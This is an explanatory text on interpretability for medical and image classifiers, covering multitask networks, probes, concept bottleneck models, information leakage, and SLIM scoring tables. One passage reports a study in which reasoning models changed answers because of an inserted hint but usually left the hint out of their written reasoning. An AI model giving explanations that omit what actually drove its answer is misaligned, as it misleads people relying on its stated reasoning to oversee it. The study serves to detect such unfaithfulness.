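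That still doesn't show whether the diagnosis is related to the findings. Coppola, Lee and Guan (2020), in *Interpreting mechanisms of prediction for skin cancer diagnosis using multi-task learning*, used the same cases to build a network that lets people inspect this connection. The diagnosis and the seven findings each have their own chain of layers, rather than sharing every layer. After each of four stages, each chain can also receive features from the other seven, and a gate multiplies each feature by a number between 0 (blocked) and 1 (let through). Training sets the gates along with the other weights. Averaging the gates between two chains gives a percentage for how much one takes from the other.

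In most versions of the network, the diagnosis took more from the other chains than any finding did, as one would hope, but the details are harder to interpret. In a version with half as many features, the diagnosis took 73% of the features from the chain for streaks and none from the chain for the blue-whitish veil, although the veil is one of the three major criteria on the checklist. That version was also less accurate at recognizing streaks, at 42% against 49% in the standard version. Coppola and colleagues suspect that the diagnosis was "stealing" features from the streaks chain. If so, the chain labeled "streaks" may have been producing features largely for the diagnosis, and the 73% doesn't mean that the network diagnoses melanoma from streaks. An open gate also doesn't show that the network uses a feature, since the next layer can give the feature a weight of zero.

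Comparing the network's outputs with each other is more informative. Coppola and colleagues applied the checklist to the network's predicted findings, with a threshold of one point, and compared the result with the network's own diagnosis. The test set contained 101 melanomas and 294 other lesions.

| Basis for calling a lesion melanoma | Melanomas found | Other lesions called melanoma |
|---|---|---|
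| Checklist, with experts' findings | 100 | 173 |
| Checklist, with the network's findings | 90 | 186 |
| The network's own diagnosis | 25 | 13 |

The checklist flagged 276 of the 395 lesions as suspicious, but the network's own diagnosis classified only 38 as melanomas, so the two must have disagreed on at least 238. The checklist's one-point threshold is deliberately cautious, which explains much of the disagreement, but a dermatologist using this network would regularly have seen suspicious findings next to a harmless diagnosis. The checklist flagged 90 melanomas using the network's findings, while the network's diagnosis missed 76.

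This network was weak: it was trained on only 413 images and chose the right diagnosis out of five in 46% of cases. Kawahara and colleagues reached 74% by also using ordinary photographs, patient data and a network pretrained on other images. A better network's outputs would probably contradict each other less often. But agreement would not prove that the diagnosis depends on the findings, since two outputs that are both usually right will usually agree.

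### Present but not necessarily used

A correct extra output proves that the shared layers contain the information it needs, but not that the main output uses this information. A network with two hidden units is enough to show why.

Let x_1 stand for how ill a patient is, and let x_2 be 1 if the patient has asthma and 0 if not. Each hidden unit copies one input, so that h_1 = x_1 and h_2 = x_2. The heads are

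main output = 1·h_1 + 0·h_2

extra output = 0·h_1 + 1·h_2

The extra output identifies every asthma patient correctly. The main output multiplies h_2 by zero, so changes in h_2 don't affect it. If the correct main answer depends only on x_1, both errors are zero, so they produce no weight changes during training. Real networks can come close to this arrangement. Caruana noted that multitask training lets hidden units specialize in one or a few outputs, and that the other outputs can ignore those units by giving them small weights.

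The same limit applies to any demonstration that a network encodes a property. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) looks for signs of patients' sex, age and race in tissue images, and warns that finding them does not show that a clinical model uses them. Such a finding does show where use is possible and therefore worth testing, because a network can't base its decision on a property if its internal values contain no trace of it.

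It might seem enough to check whether the two heads rely on the same hidden units, but a second small network defeats this check. Let h_1 = x_1 + x_2 and h_2 = x_1 − x_2, with the heads

main output = ½·h_1 + ½·h_2

extra output = ½·h_1 − ½·h_2

Substituting the inputs still gives x_1 for the main output and x_2 for the extra output, but each head now depends equally strongly on both hidden units. Someone who compared only the strength of these dependencies would conclude that the two outputs use the same information, although asthma still has no effect on the main output. Asthma raises h_1 by 1 and lowers h_2 by 1, and the two changes cancel in the main output. An analyst therefore has to examine directions, meaning combined changes in several hidden values, rather than single hidden units.

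### Testing for use

The most direct test is to change the internal values along the direction that represents a property and measure the change in the main output. As before, v and u are the weights of the main and extra heads. A small step δ along a direction d changes the extra output by δ(u·d) and the main output by δ(v·d), where the dot means multiplying the entries pair by pair and adding the products. In the second network, the asthma direction is d = (1, −1). A step along it changes the extra output by δ and leaves the main output unchanged, so the main output does not depend on asthma. If the main weights were 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the main output would change by 0.4δ.

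Choosing the direction is difficult. Suppose the main weights are 1 and 0 and the extra weights are 1 and 1. Raising either h_1 or h_2 by 1 raises the extra output by 1, but only raising h_1 changes the main output, which also rises by 1. Both steps add the same amount of the property as measured by the extra output, yet the first suggests that the main output uses the property and the second suggests that it doesn't. To choose between them, a researcher has to know how the hidden values change when the property does. This is easy for an input such as asthma, because the researcher can switch the entry on and off in a patient's record and see how the hidden values change. Intensive care isn't an input, so the researcher can only compare patients who went there with patients who didn't, and these groups differ in many other ways.

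Instead of making the change, one can calculate how sensitive the main output is to it. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, do this for named concepts and for directions that a program finds without labels. If p is the predicted probability and g is the gradient of the main output before its S-shaped curve, they measure the importance of a direction d by averaging

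p(1 − p)·(g·d)²

over many cases. The factor g·d is zero if the main output doesn't respond to the change, so the asthma direction in the second network would get a score of zero. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a case with a probability of 50% and only about 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%, which gives more weight to cases that a small change could tip. The average covers only cases near the boundary between the two answers.

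Parisini and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem. A network had to predict whether a treasure was within a certain distance, and the known concepts were the distances to the North Pole and the South Pole. Going deeper underground brought a traveler closer to both poles in a simulated round world but did not change either distance in a flat one. The researchers wanted to detect that the round world contained a relevant quantity missing from the list of concepts. Over 50 simulations of each world, a measure that weighted directions by their effect on the decision distinguished the two worlds (p = 0.005), while the same measure without the weighting did not (p = 0.12). So it can matter a good deal whether one compares concepts by where they lie in the network or by their effect on the answer, although this test was about missing concepts, not about whether a network uses a known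 one.

Retraining without the extra output can show whether that output affected the main predictions, though even random labels can affect them. If the predictions do not change, the main output may still use the information the extra output was trained to predict. For example, a network without an output for intensive care could learn to treat asthma as protective just as well as a network with one, because asthma is still among its inputs.

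A more drastic version removes the information itself. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) trains skin cancer networks in two opposite ways. One network has an extra output for the patient's sex or age, with the same weight in the loss as the diagnosis. The other has a second head that is also trained to predict sex or age, but the training penalizes the shared layers whenever that head succeeds, so they gradually lose this information. If the second network still diagnoses well, a network can manage without the information, though an ordinary one might still use it. Worse diagnoses are ambiguous, because the training may have erased medically useful features that happen to differ between men and women or between young and old.

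### Probes

Researchers can use a probe to find out what a trained network contains. They run many cases through the network, record its internal values, and train a small separate model to predict a property from them. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) did this with a network for CT scans, using linear regression to predict age and a similarly simple classifier to predict sex. The probes are deliberately simple because a powerful one might work out the property from other information in the internal values, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

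*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) compares three networks that turn images into internal values for other programs to use. On a public collection of chest X-rays, linear probes had these AUCs:

| Network | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Meta originally trained DINOv2 on general images rather than X-rays. That training gave the network no medical reason to represent a patient's sex, yet a probe could read it almost perfectly. Much of what a probe finds may be information from the image that the network has passed along. The same paper also found that patients whose demographics a network encoded more strongly were not more vulnerable in its privacy tests, which is another case where encoded information had no visible effect.

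A probe and the head of an extra output can be mathematically identical, with one weight for each internal value, but fitting a probe leaves the network unchanged, whereas training an extra output changes the shared layers. In the two-unit example, a network trained on the main output alone would need only x_1 and could drop x_2. A probe for asthma would then fail, correctly reflecting what the network contains. An extra output for asthma would succeed, but only because training it would force x_2 into the hidden units. A probe is therefore the right choice for explaining an existing classifier, since retraining with an extra output produces a different classifier, and findings about that one may not apply to the original.

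This objection matters less for a new classifier, because people will use the network that has the extra outputs. Those outputs are then likely to be more accurate than probes, because the shared layers have adapted to them. Neither method shows whether the network uses the information it contains when it classifies, but developers can apply the tests for use to both.

### Explanations in words

A language model can explain its answer in sentences, which amounts to an extra output with a very large vocabulary. *DermoGPT* (2026) applies this to the skin checklist, with instructions for a model to describe a lesion in detail and then give one label for each of the seven criteria. The sample description cites scar-like white areas and peppercorn-like blue areas as the reason for one of the labels. A dermatologist can check whether these areas are there, but not whether the model chose the label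 because of them.

In such a system, an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first, because a language model generates text one piece at a time and uses what it has already generated as input. Even then, the answer may not depend on the explanation.

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2021) tested models that gave an answer and a reason together, using commonsense questions and problems that required judging whether one sentence follows from another. Adding noise to the models' internal representation of the input made the answers and the reasons deteriorate at similar noise levels. Much the same input words also mattered for both. The researchers regarded such a link as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The noise test in particular is easy to pass. For example, noise in both inputs would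 also spoil both outputs of the two-unit network, although the main output does not use asthma.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used a stricter test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, then examined the cases where the model switched to that answer when the hint was added. The hint had almost certainly affected these decisions, so an accurate account of the reasoning should have mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but these results show that a model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out a decisive influence. The researchers could detect the omission because they had added the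 hint themselves, whereas with a photograph of a skin lesion, nobody knows in advance which influence to look for.

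## Making the decision depend on the named outputs

In a multitask network, the diagnosis and the findings both come from the shared layers, so the diagnosis can ignore the findings. A concept bottleneck model removes this side path. It first turns the image into a list of concepts, which are properties with names people understand, such as "wing is black". It then computes the decision from that list and nothing else:

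concepts ĉ = g(x)

decision ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

Here x is the image, g is usually a large network and f is a small one, sometimes just a weighted sum. The hat marks a prediction, so ĉ_1 is the model's estimate of the first concept and c_1 is the label a person gave it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks. The method resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and adds a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as the answer, but the model needs only the image to classify a new case.

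### Three training schemes

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images, while f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce

total loss = L_main(f(g(x)), y) + λ·[L_1(g_1(x), c_1) + … + L_k(g_k(x), c_k)]

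where k is the number of concepts and λ sets how much they count. With λ close to 0 the result is an ordinary single-task network, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

Independent training fits f to the true concept values, so f works well when a person supplies those values, but it isn't adjusted for g's mistakes. Sequential training fits f to g's predictions instead, so f can give leg color less weight if g predicts it poorly. Joint training also adjusts g to reduce errors in the final answer, which can make the model more accurate but can make the concept units match their names less closely.

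### Bird species and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested all three schemes on two datasets. CUB has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, and the task is to identify the species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing color and beak shape. The other dataset has 36,369 knee X-rays, and the task is to predict the severity of arthritis as a grade from 0 to 3, with 10 concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The knee column below gives the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error in grades that gives large misses more weight.

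| Network | Birds, share wrong | Knees, error in grades |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Single-task network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Multitask network | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The multitask network is the fairest comparison because it learned from the same concept labels as the bottlenecks. On birds, it beat every bottleneck by 3.7 to 8.1 percentage points. On knees, the sequential and joint bottlenecks were slightly better than both unrestricted networks. Radiologists use these ten findings to assign the severity grade, so forcing the decision through them loses little. The sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the single-task network.

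For a simplified linear model with plenty of data, Koh and colleagues derived a limit on the excess error, meaning the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable:

excess error of independent bottleneck ÷ excess error of direct model ≤ [(k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here d is the number of inputs, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the answer and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 100 inputs and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the limit is (0.1 + 0.1)/1.1, or about 18%. A bottleneck therefore helps most when the concepts are few and clearly defined, the inputs are many, and the answer is noisy.

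The bottlenecks also predicted the concepts more accurately than probes applied to a finished single-task network. On birds, the concept error was about 3% for the bottlenecks and 9% for the probes. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted images of each species onto its own type of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The single-task network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the bottlenecks misclassified 48–50%. Several species share each concept, so a concept is less closely tied to any one background. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary list of concepts would not necessarily give this protection.

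### Correcting a concept by hand

Because the decision depends on the concept values, a user can overwrite one and see the decision change. Suppose a simplified knee model computes

severity = 0.6·narrowing + 0.4·spurs

and predicts 2.0 for narrowing and 2.5 for spurs, so the severity is 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2. A radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and sets spurs to 0. The severity falls to 1.2. In a multitask network, the same correction would leave the severity at 2.2, because the severity head doesn't read the output for spurs.

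Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predictions with the recorded labels. On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent bottleneck was the most accurate model, although it had been slightly worse than the others before any corrections. In a joint model with λ at only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error because the model's units matched their names poorly. Corrections also helped less when f was a single weighted sum instead of a small network. Koh and colleagues could not explain this result, which is awkward for anyone who wants the last step to be as readable as possible.

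Correcting the bird models was harder. In the sequential and joint versions, f takes raw scores, before the S-shaped curve turns them into probabilities, and no particular raw score means "definitely yes" or "definitely no". Koh and colleagues therefore used a score near the top or bottom of the range seen in training. When they gave f probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the joint model's error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

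The gains on birds are also less impressive than they look. To reduce noise in the labels, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same 112 labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them. Opsahl and Antun (2024) found in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* that a logistic regression given only these labels and no image identified every test bird correctly. Someone who replaces enough of the model's predicted concepts with these labels is therefore giving it the answer. Koh and colleagues did leave out concepts not visible in the photograph, and they called the results optimistic.

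### How probabilities carry hidden information

The formula ŷ = f(ĉ) guarantees that the decision depends on the concept values, but not that these values mean only what their names say. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using one concept, fur. For two blurry photographs, it gives fur a probability of 0.64 for the cat and 0.61 for the dog. Both animals have fur, so the concept should be useless here. But f can compute

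score for cat = 100·(ĉ − 0.625)

The cat's score is 1.5 and the dog's is −1.5, which the S-shaped curve converts to a probability of "cat" of 82% for the cat and 18% for the dog. A user sees that both animals probably have fur but can't tell why the answers differ. This is called leakage, which means that the concept prediction carries information about the answer beyond what the concept means.

Joint training encourages this leakage. With the usual logarithmic loss, predicting 0.61 instead of 0.64 for the dog's fur raises the loss on that output by 0.05, but the loss on the answer falls from 0.69, the value for a 50% guess, to 0.20 for each animal. Leakage can also make a correction harmful. If the user confirms that the dog has fur and sets the value to 1, the score rises to 37.5 and the model classifies the dog as a cat with practical certainty.

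Separate training does not prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used images of handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed. Their only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every image. They trained g on the concepts first, then trained f to say whether a digit was odd or even. f should have been right half the time, but its accuracy was 69%. Even a low probability of "is a 4" depends on how much the image resembles a 4, so the two probabilities give f some rough information about the digit's shape.

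In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two of them. The third concept decides the answer when those two disagree, so their true labels alone allow an AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept values must also have carried information about the third. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabeled unit for the missing concept, it did not reliably learn that concept, and the named units still leaked information.

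### Yes-or-no concepts

A soft concept is a probability or a score, while a hard concept is only yes or no. Rounding both 0.61 and 0.64 to "yes" removes a difference that the classifier could have used to tell a cat from a dog. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested artificial data whose concepts had no connection with the answer, and reports high accuracy with soft concepts and roughly 50% with hard ones, which is the accuracy that unrelated concepts should give.

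On the bird photographs, the effect of rounding depends on the labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) froze trained models and measured how often a linear probe identified the species from the concept values before and after rounding. They tested a jointly trained bottleneck and a concept embedding model, which shows one probability per concept but passes f a longer list of numbers for each. They used both the majority-vote labels and the original labels, which came from one person per photograph.

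| Model | Concept labels | Species correct, soft | Species correct, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | per photograph | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Joint bottleneck | per species | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding model | per photograph | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Concept embedding model | per species | 69.7% | 69.5% |

When concepts were labeled per species, rounding the models' answers to yes or no made almost no difference. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 cases, and these models give 112 answers about 200 species. A model can recognize the species first and then report the concepts typical of it. Rounding removes the extra information in each concept's decimals, but the answers together can still identify the species.

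Hard models also tend to be less accurate. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes this to independent training, in which the two parts cannot adapt to each other. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give two other causes: the list of concepts may lack one that the decision needs, and a model that predicts each concept separately can't represent how concepts are related. For example, if a model is undecided between fur and scales and gives each a probability of 50%, treating them as independent implies a 25% chance that the animal has both. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. This improved both the concept predictions and the effect of corrections, but it is slow and makes corrections more complicated to calculate.

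### Side channels and the case for some leakage

To make up for missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a few extra yes-or-no values without names that f can read along with the named concepts. They also train a small network to estimate those values from the named concepts alone, so that a user who wants a decision based only on named concepts can switch the side channel off. Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how complete the list is:

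completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

I(y; c) is the information that the concepts give about the answer, and I(y; c, x) is the information that the concepts and the image give together. If the first is 1.5 bits and the second is 2 bits, completeness is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

Sources disagree about the drawbacks of a side channel. Havasi and colleagues report better accuracy with no harm to corrections. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) objects that the side channel sacrifices both readability and the ability to correct. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that if the side channel also carries information about bone spurs, overwriting the spurs value corrects only part of what the model uses. How much this matters depends on how much the side channel overlaps with the named concepts, which the completeness score does not measure.

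Opsahl and Antun go further and give up transparency as a goal. In their hybrid models, f receives both the concept predictions and a direct connection from earlier layers. These models were generally more accurate than bottlenecks and single-task networks, especially with few training images. They also made tiny changes to images, designed to alter an ordinary bottleneck's final answer but none of its concept predictions. This worked on 57% of the bird photographs. Such images don't arise by chance, but they show that a bottleneck can make two different decisions from the same list of predicted concepts.

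Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognize reptiles without the concept "scales" must either get the missing information some other way or be inaccurate. He considers some leakage harmless as long as corrections still improve the answers, which developers can encourage by also training the model with all the predicted concepts replaced by the true ones. In the fur example, such training would stop f from treating a value of 1 as proof of a cat.

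Critics reply that users of a leaky model can no longer reconstruct its reasoning from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. His argument is less convincing for hard models without a side channel, because anyone can recompute such a model's decision from the answers it displays, even though it may be wrong more often. The argument is strong for a user who mainly wants accurate predictions that respond to corrections, but weaker for one who wants to check the grounds of a decision.

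### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Saralajew and colleagues estimated how much of the published accuracy on CUB the concepts can explain. They first compared the concept labels given to each photograph with those assigned to its species, and found that the two agree for only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Even among judgments the annotators were certain of, agreement is just 84%. Tails and legs are often out of view, and males and females of one species can look different. A model that matches the species-level concept labels 95% of the time must therefore be predicting concepts that the photograph does not show.

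They then trained classifiers on the labels for each photograph, without the image. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. Because the labels are noisy and an image contains finer detail than yes-or-no labels, 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, but the gap still needs to be explained.

Part of the concept embedding model's accuracy comes from information that bypasses the displayed concepts. With species labels, the model identified 76.9% of the birds, but a probe given only its displayed probabilities identified 69.7%. With photograph labels, the difference was larger, 67.5% against 52.2%. For the joint bottleneck, the differences were 3.6 points with species labels and 1.0 point with photograph labels, which may partly come from training f and the probe in different ways.

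Most of the extra accuracy was in the concept scores themselves. To find out how it got there, Saralajew and colleagues built a model with four restrictions. Each concept score depends on one small patch of the image, and each concept has features of its own instead of sharing them with the others. The score depends only on the direction of the feature vector and not on its length, because in an ordinary bottleneck large vectors switched on many concepts at once. Finally, the model trains on the concept labels alone and never on the species. They then varied the size of the patch, and in one version added training on the species:

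| What each score can see | Training | Concepts correct | Species correct, from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the scores came from outside the patch. Adding species training made the scores better at revealing the species but much worse at describing the bird, which is the reverse of what a bottleneck is for.

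The restricted model's 42.8% is close to the 37.5% that the labels support, which the audit cites as a sign that the leaks are closed. The comparison is loose because the 42.8% comes from training on species labels and the 37.5% from photograph labels. When trained on photograph labels, the restricted model got 25.2%. Changing the patch size also required a different type of network, so the drop may not be due to the patch alone.

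Even the restricted model often based a concept on the wrong part of the bird. With species labels, the deciding patch was near the correct part in 80% of cases for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. The model had learned to predict wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the best guide to the species. Labels for each photograph raised the body figure to 46%, but the figures for tails and legs were only 8% and 4%.

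When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, the concept embedding model's probability for that concept fell by only 0.03 on average, little more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, and someone reading the list of concepts could not have told why.

The audit recommends identifying the source of any extra accuracy before crediting the concepts, though it doesn't call for removing every such source. It also recommends that developers publish four results alongside a model's accuracy: how well the displayed scores alone predict the answer, how much any hidden values behind the scores reveal about the answer, how well the concept labels alone predict it, and, where the model allows the test, whether the scores respond to the right part of the image. The audit covered only one dataset, CUB, and did not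 test corrections directly. But CUB is the standard test for these models, so the audit casts doubt on many published comparisons.

### Measuring leakage and finding missing concepts

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer that soft concepts add to hard ones:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits. The fur example has equally many cats and dogs, so knowing that the animal has fur leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether the probability is 0.64 or 0.61 leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

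*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two measures of leakage. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept contains about the answer than its true value does. Interconcept leakage is how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than their true values do. Both are zero if nothing leaks. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and 0.012 respectively, and a concept embedding model scored about twice as high on both, at 0.098 and 0.024. An energy-based design, ECBM, scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the model uses its concepts to make the decision.

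None of these measures can say which concept is missing. Parisini and colleagues' 2026 work on concept frustration, with its example of travelers who know only their distances to the two poles, looks for clues in the way concepts fit together. Parisini and colleagues compare the known concepts with directions that a program finds inside a large network without labels. Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.5, since getting closer to one pole usually means moving away from the other. The program finds a direction, in fact depth, whose similarities to the distances are −0.6 and −0.7. Because both of these are negative, the distances move together as depth changes, which contradicts the −0.5. The rule is that a pair of concepts is frustrated if

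sign of (similarity between the two concepts) ≠ sign of (product of their similarities to the direction)

The size of the product, here 0.42, measures how serious the conflict is. In tests on language and images, adding the missing concept changed how the model related the known concepts and brought them closer to the large network's representation. But the method finds only an unnamed direction, so a person still has to work out what it stands for.

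### The cost of labels

Labeling is the main added work in building a bottleneck model. CUB's original list has 312 attributes, so labeling all its photographs takes about 3.7 million judgments, even with only one annotator per photograph. In medicine the annotators have to be specialists. Koh and colleagues point out that the extra work may still be worthwhile if a doctor is looking at the image anyway and the model then needs data from fewer patients, as it did with the knee X-rays.

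Language and vision models can now do much of this labeling. In early versions, a language model proposed concepts and another model, typically CLIP, scored how well each one matched an image. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found that the resulting concepts often did not fit the image, and that some, such as "loud music", were not visual. In their method, a language model lists visual features for each class, and an object detector tries to draw a box around each feature in each image. The method discards low-confidence boxes and any concept the detector never finds.

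Automatic lists can be very long, which makes leakage worse. Srivastava and colleagues proved that if f is a weighted sum, even meaningless concepts can support an accurate classifier. If the network has d internal values and each of k "concepts" is a random weighted sum of them, the error in imitating a linear classifier applied directly to those values is at most proportional to 1 − k/d. With 512 internal values, 512 random concepts can reproduce that classifier exactly. The researchers therefore compare models by their accuracy when each decision is limited to about five concepts. By this measure, their method beat earlier ones by 4 to 51 percentage points.

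Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, improved on this by another 2.5 points, averaging 71.1% accuracy on four datasets. Their model was still about 4 points less accurate than CLIP when both were adapted to the dataset, and about 10 points less accurate on datasets that neither had been trained for.

Both methods use the detector to look only for features that the language model listed for the image's true class, so a photograph of a crow can't get the label "red wing". This prevents many mistakes, but it also ties the labels to the class, so a model can again predict the concepts well by recognizing the class first. The detector at least checks that a feature is visible, which the majority vote on CUB did not. Automatic labeling also needs concepts that can be put into words and a vision model that works well in the field, and Espinosa Zarlenga notes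 that highly specialized tasks often have neither.

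## How a supersparse linear integer model is built

SLIM starts from facts that already have names, such as a patient's age group or blood pressure, so nobody has to label concepts, and it doesn't need the large network that a concept bottleneck model uses to turn an image into named concepts. Choosing the points is difficult because 33 yes-or-no inputs and points from −10 to 10 allow 21³³, or about 4 × 10⁴³, possible tables, even before anyone has set a threshold. SLIM therefore assigns each table a number that measures how bad it is, and a solver (a general-purpose program for optimization problems) searches for the table with the lowest number.

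### What the method minimizes

Suppose there are N past cases and P inputs. The label y_i is +1 if patient i has the disease and −1 if not, and total_i is the patient's total, including the constant λ_0 that plays the part of the threshold. SLIM looks for the points λ that minimize

(share of cases with y_i·total_i ≤ 0) + C_0·(number of inputs with nonzero points) + ε·(sum of the sizes of the points)

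The first part is the 0–1 loss, the share of training cases that the table misclassifies. A case is classified correctly only if its total has the same sign as its label, which makes their product positive. A total of zero counts as an error for either label.

A patient on the wrong side by 1 point adds as much to the 0–1 loss as one on the wrong side by 50. Logistic regression instead minimizes a smooth loss that keeps growing as a case moves further to the wrong side, so a few unusual records can change its coefficients a lot. Ustun and Rudin prefer the 0–1 loss partly for this reason. However, it rules out the gradient method used for neural networks, because a small change in the points usually leaves the number of errors the same and so doesn't show which direction to move in.

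The second part keeps the table short. C_0 is the most training accuracy that SLIM will give up to drop one input. With 1,000 patients and C_0 = 0.005, an input stays in the table only if the best table without it would misclassify at least five more patients. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) gives the useful range of C_0 as 1/(N·P) to 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of training cases and P is the number of inputs. Below 1/(N·P), the penalties for all the inputs together amount to less than one misclassified case, so SLIM finds the most accurate table possible with the allowed points. Above 1 − 1/N, it finds the shortest table, regardless of its accuracy.

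The third part only breaks ties. The rules x_1 + x_2 > 0 and 2x_1 + 2x_2 > 0 classify every case identically and use the same two inputs, so the first two parts of the formula have the same value for both. The sizes of the points add up to 2 in the first rule and 4 in the second, so the ε term is smaller for the first, which is therefore chosen. As Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013) explain in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, this discards a large number of equivalent tables. For the term to only break ties, ε has to be small enough that the whole term is always less than the penalty for one misclassified case and the penalty for one input. If there are 1,000 patients, C_0 is 0.005 and the sizes of the points can add up to at most 100, any ε below 0.001/100 = 0.00001 is small enough.

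### The integer program

An integer program is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The count of misclassified cases is not a linear function of the points, so Ustun and Rudin add helper variables that do the counting. The program minimizes

(ψ_1 + … + ψ_N)/N + Φ_1 + … + Φ_P

under these constraints, with one copy for each case i or each input j:

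| Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|
| M_i·ψ_i ≥ γ − y_i·total_i | makes ψ_i equal 1 if the table misclassifies case i |
| Φ_j = C_0·α_j + ε·β_j | adds up the penalties for input j |
| −Λ_j·α_j ≤ λ_j ≤ Λ_j·α_j | makes α_j equal 1 if input j has any points |
| −β_j ≤ λ_j ≤ β_j | makes β_j the size of the points |
| λ_j comes from a fixed list, such as −10 to 10 | keeps the points small and whole |
| ψ_i and α_j are 0 or 1 | rules out half an error or half an input |

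Λ_j is the largest number of points that input j may have. If α_j is 0, the third line becomes 0 ≤ λ_j ≤ 0, so the model leaves out input j. If α_j is 1 and Λ_j is 10, for example, the points can be any integer from −10 to 10, but the input incurs the penalty C_0.

The first line works in a similar way. Let γ be 0.5, and take a patient who has the disease but whose total is −5. The right-hand side is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, so ψ_i has to be 1. If the total is +3, the right-hand side is −2.5. Either value of ψ_i then satisfies the line, and minimizing sets it to 0. With yes-or-no inputs, all totals are whole numbers, so a correct total is at least 1 away from zero and any γ between 0 and 1 gives the same result. For inputs on a finer scale, Ustun and Rudin set γ to 0.1, which assumes that no correct total is closer to zero than that.

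The constant M_i has to be large enough for ψ_i = 1 to satisfy the line even in the worst case. If λ_0 and the points lie between −10 and 10 and the patient has three of the findings, the total can be on the wrong side by at most 40, so M_i = 40.5 is enough. Without limits on the points, there would be no worst case to calculate, and someone would have to guess M_i.

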